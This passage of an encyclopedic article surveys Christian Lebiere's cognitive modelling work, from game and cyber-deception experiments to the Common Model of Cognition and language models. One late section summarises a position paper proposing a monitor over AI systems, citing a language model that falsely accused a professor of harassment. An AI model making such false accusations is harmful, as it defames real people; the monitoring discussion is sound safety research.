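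A version that tracked the opponent's last two moves beat one that tracked only the last move, and five people beat the one-move version by a similar margin. The model also predicted that the one-move version would be the harder opponent at first, because it has only nine possible sequences to learn, while the two-move version has 27. Lebiere and West then tested this prediction by having eight other people play 30 rounds against each version. The players did worse against the one-move version, and the difference was statistically significant, though the sample was tiny.

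Lebiere, Wallach and West adapted this model to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. For each of its two moves, the model retrieved the most likely outcome from memory, then chose the move with the better payoff. It could therefore learn to cooperate if its memories were mostly of its cooperation being returned and its defections punished. Gonzalez and Lebiere compared ten pairs of simulated players with ten human pairs from a 1976 study.

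| | Both cooperated | Both defected | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Model | 54% | 32% | 14% |

The model also reproduced a sharp split between pairs that the averages don't show. Six pairs of people mostly cooperated and three mostly defected, and the simulated pairs divided the same way. However, the simulated defectors defected more consistently, with both players defecting in 92% to 95% of rounds, compared with 54%, 58% and 83% for the three human pairs. When Lebiere and his colleagues applied the model to ten other games, changing only the payoffs, its outcome percentages correlated at 0.825 with people's.

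In *Generalization of Learning in Games of Strategic Interaction* (2012), Juvina, Lebiere and colleagues asked whether people carry what they learn in one game into another. They had 60 pairs play 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and 200 of Chicken, in either order. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best lasting plan was for both players to cooperate and earn 1 point each per round. In Chicken, a player who gave way lost 1 point while the other gained 10, so taking turns giving way earned each player an average of 4.5 points per round.

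Pairs found the best plan for a game more often if they had already played the other game, even though the two plans look quite different. Players who trusted each other more after the first game also cooperated more in the second. The correlation was 0.28 when the second game was Chicken and 0.47 when it was the prisoner's dilemma. This doesn't prove that trust explains why the first game helped, because some pairs may have been more cooperative from the start.

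The model of these results used remembered cases to predict the other player's move, but it chose its own moves by reinforcement learning, which favours actions that have brought rewards. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Strategic Interaction* (Juvina, Lebiere and Gonzalez, 2015), a trust mechanism also changed what counted as a reward as the players' relationship developed. With that addition, one model could account for both games and for the transfer between them.

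### Deceptive warnings in cyber defence

In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) used instance-based learning to study how attackers respond to bluffs. Participants played employees trying to steal data from six computers, while two security analysts monitored one computer each. For each computer, players saw the reward for a successful attack, the penalty for being caught and the chance that an analyst was watching. After picking one, they might see a warning that an analyst was monitoring it, and they could then attack or withdraw for zero points.

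Monitored computers always gave a warning, but so did about half of the unmonitored ones. If *m* is the chance of monitoring, *R* the reward and *L* the size of the penalty, the chance of a false warning on an unmonitored computer was

*q* = *mL* / ((1 − *m*)*R*)

One computer had a reward and a penalty of 5 points each and a 36% chance of being monitored, so *q* was about 0.56. True and false warnings were therefore equally common, and attacking after a warning gained nothing on average. The designers of this scheme assumed that a perfectly rational attacker would always withdraw when warned, and so would attack on a third of trials.

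The 290 people in the analysis attacked far more often. Each belonged to one of three groups and played 100 trials after a short practice.

| Group | Trials with an attack |
|---|---|
| No warnings | 98.4% |
| True and false warnings | 79.4% |
| The same, with the rate of false warnings shown | 81.1% |

When warned, people attacked about 72% of the time, whether the warning was true or false. Attacking after a warning had the same average value as withdrawing, so it was not necessarily a mistake. The prediction that rational attackers would withdraw depends on the assumption that they break ties in the defender's favour. The three groups did not differ in the total points they earned.

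The researchers ran 1,000 simulated attackers in each condition. For the group that saw warnings but not the rate of false warnings, the typical gap between the model's attack rate and people's was 4 percentage points, and the trial-by-trial correlation was 0.72. For the group that also saw that rate, the gap was 13 points, but it fell to 4 when the researchers left the rate out of the model, which suggests that people ignored it. Without warnings the gap was only 2 points, but this was a weak test of the model because nearly everyone attacked nearly every time.

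To explain why people kept attacking, Cranford and colleagues had the model store expected outcomes as well as actual ones. Suppose it predicts a gain of 4 points but loses 5. If both memories are equally strong, they average −0.5 instead of −5, so the loss discourages the next attack less. The researchers described this as a form of confirmation bias. An earlier version without stored expectations attacked after only about half of the warnings. Because they had revised that version to represent human behaviour better, the close match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

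### How much does the theory predict?

The strongest objection to instance-based models, also often made against ACT-R, is that the modeller has enough freedom to fit almost any result. The modeller decides which features of a situation to store, whether to save expectations and which memories the model starts with. In another experiment with the same attack game, about 45% of players seemed to ignore the warnings, and the model that matched them left the warnings out of its stored cases. Gonzalez (2023) herself described the theory as precise in some respects and vague in others.

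In earlier work, Gonzalez and Lebiere acknowledged that researchers had often adjusted cognitive models after the fact to reproduce people's behaviour, and said that models are more useful when they predict what people will do in new situations. The model has made some successful predictions of this kind, including in the ten additional games. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020), it predicted that attackers would heed deceptive warnings more often if the defender adapted the warnings to them, and experiments with people confirmed this. According to the 2021 paper, the improvements from such methods were slight.

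Different researchers have also arrived at similar models independently. In *Convergence and Constraints*, Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick compared two models of the same dynamic control task, one built in ACT-R and the other based on a theory of how experts recognize familiar situations. Both models learned from instances and needed the same breakthrough to perform satisfactorily, but neither performed as well as people.

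An instance-based learning model of repeated choice can run on ACT-R's equations for activation, recall and blending, without its modules for vision or movement. *Validating instance-based learning mechanisms outside of ACT-R* (Gonzalez, Dutt and Lebiere, 2013) examined the mechanisms in this simpler form. Gonzalez and Dutt (2011) had already used the theory to argue that the same process underlies experiments in which people sample the options freely before a final choice and experiments in which every choice counts. Leaving out the other modules makes the theory easier to test, but a successful model then supports ACT-R's account of memory, not the architecture as a whole.

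### Machine theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or are likely to do. Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2024) argued in *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind* that a machine needs a version of this ability to work well with people. They required the machine's model of human thinking to reproduce the full diversity of human behaviour, adapt to an individual from very little data, and explain its predictions in terms of that person's thought processes.

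They tested their approach in a rescue game built in Minecraft, a video game set in a world made of blocks. Teams of three searched a building for victims. Critical victims were worth more points but took longer to rescue and died halfway through the game. A player could treat victims in the order they found them, or treat the critical victims first and come back for the rest. The model estimated how many points each strategy would earn and how long it would take, and predicted that the player would choose the one with more points per unit of time.

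After each prediction, the program stored what the player had done and the result, so the model always worked from that player's experience. The model's accuracy rose from about 85% to 100% after 20 to 25 decisions. Predicting the player's most frequent past choice came close to that accuracy but improved less with experience, and predicting a repeat of the last choice did much worse.

The starting accuracy of 85% overstated the model's ability to predict players' choices. Some rooms held only critical victims, so either prediction counted as correct, and the model's initial memories favoured the strategy that players tended to prefer. When the researchers removed both advantages, accuracy began at chance and still reached the same final level. This is good evidence that the model can learn one person's preference quickly, but much weaker evidence for the other two requirements, because a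 choice between two strategies covers little of the diversity of human behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether anyone found the model's explanations useful. Unlike the cyber-attack model, this one did not store its own expectations, which shows how much the theory leaves to the modeller.

*Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* (2026) raises the related concern that in simple worlds, a program can use shortcuts that look like theory of mind without inferring hidden motives. The concern is about CogToM, an instance-based program that predicted the actions and false beliefs of artificial agents in a simple grid about as well as human observers did, with the same kinds of mistakes. The Minecraft game ran in real time, which is closer to ordinary life, but the model still reduced it to a choice between two options.

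Lebiere and his colleagues also offered a simpler approach that does not require a model of the whole task. It follows the idea behind ACT-UP, a toolkit by David Reitter and Lebiere that lets programmers use individual ACT-R mechanisms in their own code. The researchers predict only what those mechanisms constrain. In the rescue game this was memory, because players had to remember victims they had found but not finished helping. The researchers defined a player's cognitive load as

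load = Σᵢ e^((τ − *A*ᵢ)/*t*)

where *A*ᵢ is the activation of the memory of victim *i* and τ is the threshold for recall. A memory exactly at the threshold adds 1 to the load. If *t* is 1, a memory one unit above the threshold adds only 0.37, and one that is a unit below adds 2.72.

Teams with a higher load forgot more victims. In games where AI assistants used the measure to decide when to step in, the link between load and errors largely disappeared. Lebiere and his colleagues took this as a sign that the assistants were preventing errors caused by overload. That is plausible, but the correlation could weaken without the number of errors falling, and the assistants did other things that could have helped.

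They also argued that people will trust machines more if they can inspect the reasons behind a prediction, which is easier with a cognitive model than with a system whose workings are hidden. They said such models could estimate, among other things, trust calibration, which means matching trust to a partner's reliability. Their experiments measured choices, memory load and errors, but not trust.

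The earlier trust model from the repeated games suggests that constantly calibrating trust could even be harmful. When two players keep defecting, each round gives them more reason to distrust each other. For cooperation to begin, one of them has to trust the other more than the evidence justifies.

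## The Common Model of Cognition and Lebiere's views on language models

ACT-R has many competitors. Writing for a general audience in *Thinking About Thinking*, Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird (2022) cited a count of nearly 50 active cognitive architectures. In 2017, John Laird, Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom tried to set out what the main architectures have in common. They called this a "standard model of the mind", after the Standard Model of particle physics, and later renamed it the Common Model of Cognition. It covers "humanlike" minds, meaning human minds and any others similar enough to describe in the same way.

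### Three architectures with a shared history

Work on the Common Model began at a 2013 symposium on integrated cognition, where researchers reached an initial agreement about the parts a humanlike mind needs. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom then extended that agreement by comparing the three architectures they had helped build.

ACT-R came from psychology and contributed detailed theories of memory and timing. Soar, which Laird, Rosenbloom and Allen Newell began in the early 1980s, came from AI. Soar solves a problem by applying operators, which change the current state, until it reaches the goal. When it cannot choose an operator, it sets up a smaller problem to decide and learns a new rule from the solution. Rosenbloom later built Sigma, which combines this kind of problem solving with reasoning about probabilities.

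The three had grown more alike over time. For example, Soar originally kept all its long-term knowledge in rules and only later gained a separate memory for facts, which ACT-R had always had. But they did not converge independently, since Newell was Anderson's colleague at Carnegie Mellon and Rosenbloom worked on both Soar and Sigma. Some of the agreement may simply reflect this common background.

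Critics raised similar doubts as soon as the proposal appeared. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, questioned the standard of evidence for the convergence. Hinrichs and Forbus (2017), in *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds*, thought the comparison with physics failed because psychology has no symmetry laws to generate predictions and no agreed level of detail for describing a mind. They also warned that a premature standard could push promising alternatives aside.

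### Parts and assumptions

The Common Model has five parts. The table also gives the brain regions that researchers have matched to them.

| Part | What it does | Brain region |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Holds the current situation and goals | Prefrontal cortex |
| Declarative memory | Stores facts and experiences | Hippocampus and nearby temporal lobe |
| Procedural memory | Stores skills, as something like rules | Basal ganglia |
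| Perception | Takes in information from the senses | Sensory cortex |
| Action | Controls movement | Motor cortex |

The parts exchange information mainly through working memory. When a driver sees the brake lights of the car ahead, perception puts that fact into working memory. Procedural memory compares its rules with everything in working memory and selects one action, such as moving a foot to the brake or searching declarative memory for another route. The result changes working memory, and the next cycle begins. In people, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, as in ACT-R.

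Sixteen assumptions specify how the parts work, and several rule out serious alternatives. Processing is parallel within and between the parts, but behaviour is sequential because each cycle selects only one action. Planning has no separate module and has to emerge from many ordinary cycles. Long-term memories consist of symbols with numbers attached, such as how recently a person used a fact or how useful a rule has been, so the model is neither purely symbolic nor purely a neural network. Learning happens automatically, a little at a time, as a side effect of whatever the mind is doing.

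Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom included in the model only features that they thought the field could agree were necessary, and left out those that were merely useful. This makes the model hard to object to but also hard to test. The model also can't be run as a program.

### A test with brain scans

Andrea Stocco of the University of Washington led the main attempt to test the Common Model, published in 2021 with Laird, Lebiere, Rosenbloom and others. They used brain scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of data from healthy young adults. The participants had performed six tasks covering working memory, recognizing emotions, decisions, analogies, language, arithmetic and judging social situations.

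Stocco and his colleagues treated the five parts as five connected brain regions and asked which pattern of connections best explained the activity. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, gave the basic equation of the method, dynamic causal modelling:

d*y*/d*t* = *Ay* + *Cx*

Here *y* is the activity of the five regions, *x* is the input from the task, *C* gives the effect of the input on each region, and *A* gives the strength of each connection between regions. An architecture determines which connections in *A* exist. The program then finds the strengths that best fit a person's scans, with a penalty for complexity.

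They compared the Common Model with six other networks. In three of these, all communication passed through a single hub, either working, procedural or declarative memory. The network with procedural memory as the hub drew on Anderson's work. The other three were hierarchies that led from perception to action, with procedural memory at different points. The Common Model fitted better than all six.

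This is useful evidence about how information flows between large regions of the brain, but the method can only rank the networks researchers give it. All seven had the same five regions, and the Common Model's network was roughly the one with working memory as its hub, plus a direct link between perception and action. The test did not examine whether memories are symbolic, whether each cycle selects one action or whether a cycle takes 50 milliseconds. It also did not compare the Common Model with other cognitive architectures, since the six alternative networks were not versions of any of them.

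Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, partly addressed the first of these limits. They looked for connections in the same data without starting from a list of candidates, by testing whether past activity in one region helped predict activity in another. The network they found shared many connections with the Common Model.

Sibert and her colleagues then repeated the comparison with 168 people who were resting in the scanner. The Common Model again fitted the data best, with the evidence favouring it over every rival by a factor of more than 10²⁵⁰. The factor is so large because the calculation assumes that everyone has the same architecture and multiplies the evidence from all 168 people. An average factor of about 31 per person is enough to reach it. When they allowed different networks to fit different people, as in the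 2021 study, they found a 96.4% probability that the Common Model was the best fit for more people than any rival.

Connection strengths at rest closely matched those during the tasks, with an average correlation of 0.83. Sibert and her colleagues concluded that a single general-purpose network operates in both conditions. But the similarity could also mean that the method picks up the brain's fixed wiring more than anything specific to thinking through a task.

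### Emotion and metacognition

The original model left out emotion. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, posted December 2024) suggested two new modules. A metacognitive assessment module would monitor the rest of the system and produce simple judgements, such as surprise or familiarity. An emotion module would combine these judgements with signals from the body and the senses into a few numbers, such as how pleasant and how arousing a situation is. Those numbers could change which action procedural memory selects or which memories come to mind. They could also affect the body, as when someone recognizes a verbal threat and tenses up.

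Lebiere co-authored this proposal, which grew out of a 2022 workshop. The group asked for the workshop participants' views in two rounds of emails but could not reach a consensus even among them.

Metacognition more broadly is reasoning about one's own thinking. Some architectures give this job to a supervisor that sits above ordinary thought. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, published in June 2025, argued that the ordinary cycle can do it if working memory contains the right information. They proposed three additions:

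- signals from each module about its own state, such as a failed attempt to recall something or a feeling of knowing the answer
- a memory for past episodes, separate from the memory for facts
- a way to represent imagined situations without confusing them with the real one

One of their examples is a one-armed robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator. It opens the door, puts one item inside, closes the door and repeats this for the next item. Its instructor tells it to do better. The robot retrieves its record of what it did and finds that it kept closing the door and immediately reopening it. It then imagines having just put an item away with others still on the counter, and suppresses the action of closing the door. Its normal learning mechanism turns this into a rule for next time.

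Soar already has versions of all three additions. ACT-R has no separate memory for episodes and no built-in way to mark a situation as imagined, so modellers have to set up their own conventions. Adopting the proposal would therefore change Lebiere's architecture more than Laird's.

Neither extension is part of the Common Model yet. In *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that the field had reached no consensus on emotion or metacognition. They matched parts of the Common Model to four theories of consciousness, a subject on which ACT-R had scored poorly in the Newell Test. For example, they paired working memory with the "global workspace" that one theory says makes information available throughout the brain. These structural similarities don't show that a machine built this way would be conscious.

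### What Lebiere has said about language models

In July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird wrote that AIs that produce fluent text can give "the false impression of a mind at work". They described such programs as specialized systems that carry out narrow tasks after massive training, whereas people learn quickly and can take on almost any task. They thought the Common Model could guide research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a broad range of tasks, though they accepted that someone might build an AGI that works nothing like a human mind.

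Lebiere made his most specific comments in the abstract of a talk on 11 June 2024, UQAM's *From Large Language Models to Cognitive Architectures* (2024). He credited language models with an "uncanny ability" to hold vast amounts of information and draw on it to answer many kinds of questions. But he said they are not "truly generative", because they depend on massive amounts of external data for their initial training and on smaller but still significant amounts of human feedback afterwards. He also wrote that cognitive architectures, his own field, have often struggled to scale up to real-world challenges. He argued that the two approaches share a surprising number of assumptions about humanlike intelligence, which makes a "deep integration" possible.

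This is an unusual use of "generative". Computer scientists normally call a model generative if it can produce new examples of the kind of data it learned from, as language models can. Lebiere's objection is about where language models get their knowledge. The objection also applies to some extent to people, who learn a great deal from books and teachers, and to ACT-R models, whose productions usually come from the person who built them.

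His later talks developed the idea of integration. In *Convergence across the Bands of Cognition*, given on 10 April 2025, Lebiere (2025) organized his argument around Newell's "bands", levels of human activity that range from split-second brain processes to the much slower behaviour of groups. At the neural level, he said, researchers can join cognitive architectures to neural networks to make neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural learning with explicit symbols and rules. At the rational level, mechanisms that reflect the statistics of the environment produce sensible behaviour, while the limits of those mechanisms produce biases. At the social level, interactions among many simulated people can produce the behaviour of organizations. He listed a roadmap to AGI among the field's current challenges.

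In July 2025 he gave a talk called "Integrating cognitive architectures and generative models" at a joint conference of mathematical psychologists and cognitive modellers (Lebiere, 2025, in *Session 3*). The abstract of his talk on 4 June 2026, *Knowledge and reasoning across the bands of cognition* (UQAM, 2026), again presented neuro-symbolic systems as a way to combine the strengths of neural and symbolic approaches, but did not mention language models or AGI. The database csauthors.net lists at least 118 of his papers from 1989 to 2025, and none has a title about AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation.

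### How the two could fit together

One similarity between ACT-R and language models is visible in their mathematics. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words as it produces the next one. In simplified form, it computes

output = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ)

Here *v*ᵢ is information from earlier word *i*, and *s*ᵢ is a score for how relevant it is. Lebiere's blending equation has the same form, with activation divided by *t* in place of the score. But ACT-R calculates activation from a fixed theory of how memories fade, while a language model learns from its training data how to score relevance.

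A larger difference is that the Common Model assumes continuous learning, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. One workaround is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches an external store for relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt. In *The Irrational LLM* (2025), Sun, Lyu and colleagues, including Lebiere, used a weighted version of this technique to build cognitive agents.

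ACT-R's equations show how weighting memories could make such an agent irrational in a human way. Suppose a driver took 20 minutes over a bridge 16 days ago and 40 minutes yesterday. At the usual decay rate, a memory's strength falls with the square root of its age, so the newer memory is four times as strong. If *t* is 1 and nothing else differs, the two memories get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the driver expects the trip to take 36 minutes instead of the average of 30. A program could give a language model its stored memories in those proportions, so that recent events influence its answers more. The weakness of this approach is that the model's answers might still follow its training instead of the weighting.

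Sievers, who works separately from Lebiere, divided the work between a language model and ACT-R differently in *Retrieving Memories from a Cognitive Architecture using Language Models*. In his social robot, a language model uses what the robot sees and hears to find the right chunks in an ACT-R model, and ACT-R's productions then determine what the robot does. This keeps the decisions in rules that people can read, but someone has to write those rules.

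A third possibility is to have one system check another. Lebiere was the third of six authors on *Metacognitive AI* (Wei, Shakarian and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that came out of a 2023 workshop sponsored by the US Army Research Office. The paper starts from failures such as a language model that falsely accused a professor of sexual harassment and a robot that crushed a man to death after mistaking him for a box. It represents an ordinary AI system as a function *f* and adds a second function, *g*, to monitor it. In one arrangement, *g* selects either *f* or an alternative for each input.

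They thought neuro-symbolic systems suited this job because explicit rules can expose a neural network's mistakes. In one existing example, a program learned rules for when a neural network misclassified people's movements, used them to correct it, and did better than the leading network at the time. They also cited earlier work by Lebiere and others, which proposed modelling both the AI and its user so that the AI could explain its decisions when they differed from what the user expected. Wei and his colleagues ran no new experiments. Their separate monitor differs from the single cycle that Lebiere and Laird proposed a year later, although an engineer's safeguard doesn't have to work like a human mind.

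### The claims after 2026

The 2022 description of language models as narrow no longer fits. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat human professionals on 41.3% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index test.

If "truly generative" means able to produce something really new, the mathematical results of 2026 refute the 2024 claim. In May, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the famous Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz,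 who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

But Lebiere's reason was that language models depend on outside data and human feedback, and they still learn from enormous amounts of human writing before they prove anything. They may need less human feedback in mathematics, because a program can check a proof and developers can use the result in training. The proofs show that a system can depend heavily on other people's knowledge and still be original.

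They also strengthen the case against designing a mind by hand. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power keep beating systems built around researchers' ideas of how people think. No system built on ACT-R or Soar has produced results comparable to those of 2026. This makes the proposers' hope that the Common Model would guide research towards AGI much harder to defend. It doesn't refute the model as a description of humanlike minds, since the proposers allowed for other kinds of intelligence.

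Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and his colleagues presented in 2025, challenges cognitive architectures as a way to model human psychology. They converted data from about 160 psychology experiments, on topics including memory, decisions and reasoning about probability, into text and used it to fine-tune a language model to predict people's choices. ACT-R researchers usually build a separate model for each task, while Centaur is a single model for all of these experiments.

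A cognitive architecture still has two possible advantages. Its equations can be used to explain each prediction, for example by showing that a memory has faded, whereas Centaur's weights do not directly explain why a person made a choice. It can also work with very little data, as Lebiere's model of the rescue game did. Neither advantage matters much if the explanation is wrong. A fair comparison would have both kinds of model predict people's choices in new experiments, without adjusting either model after the results are in.
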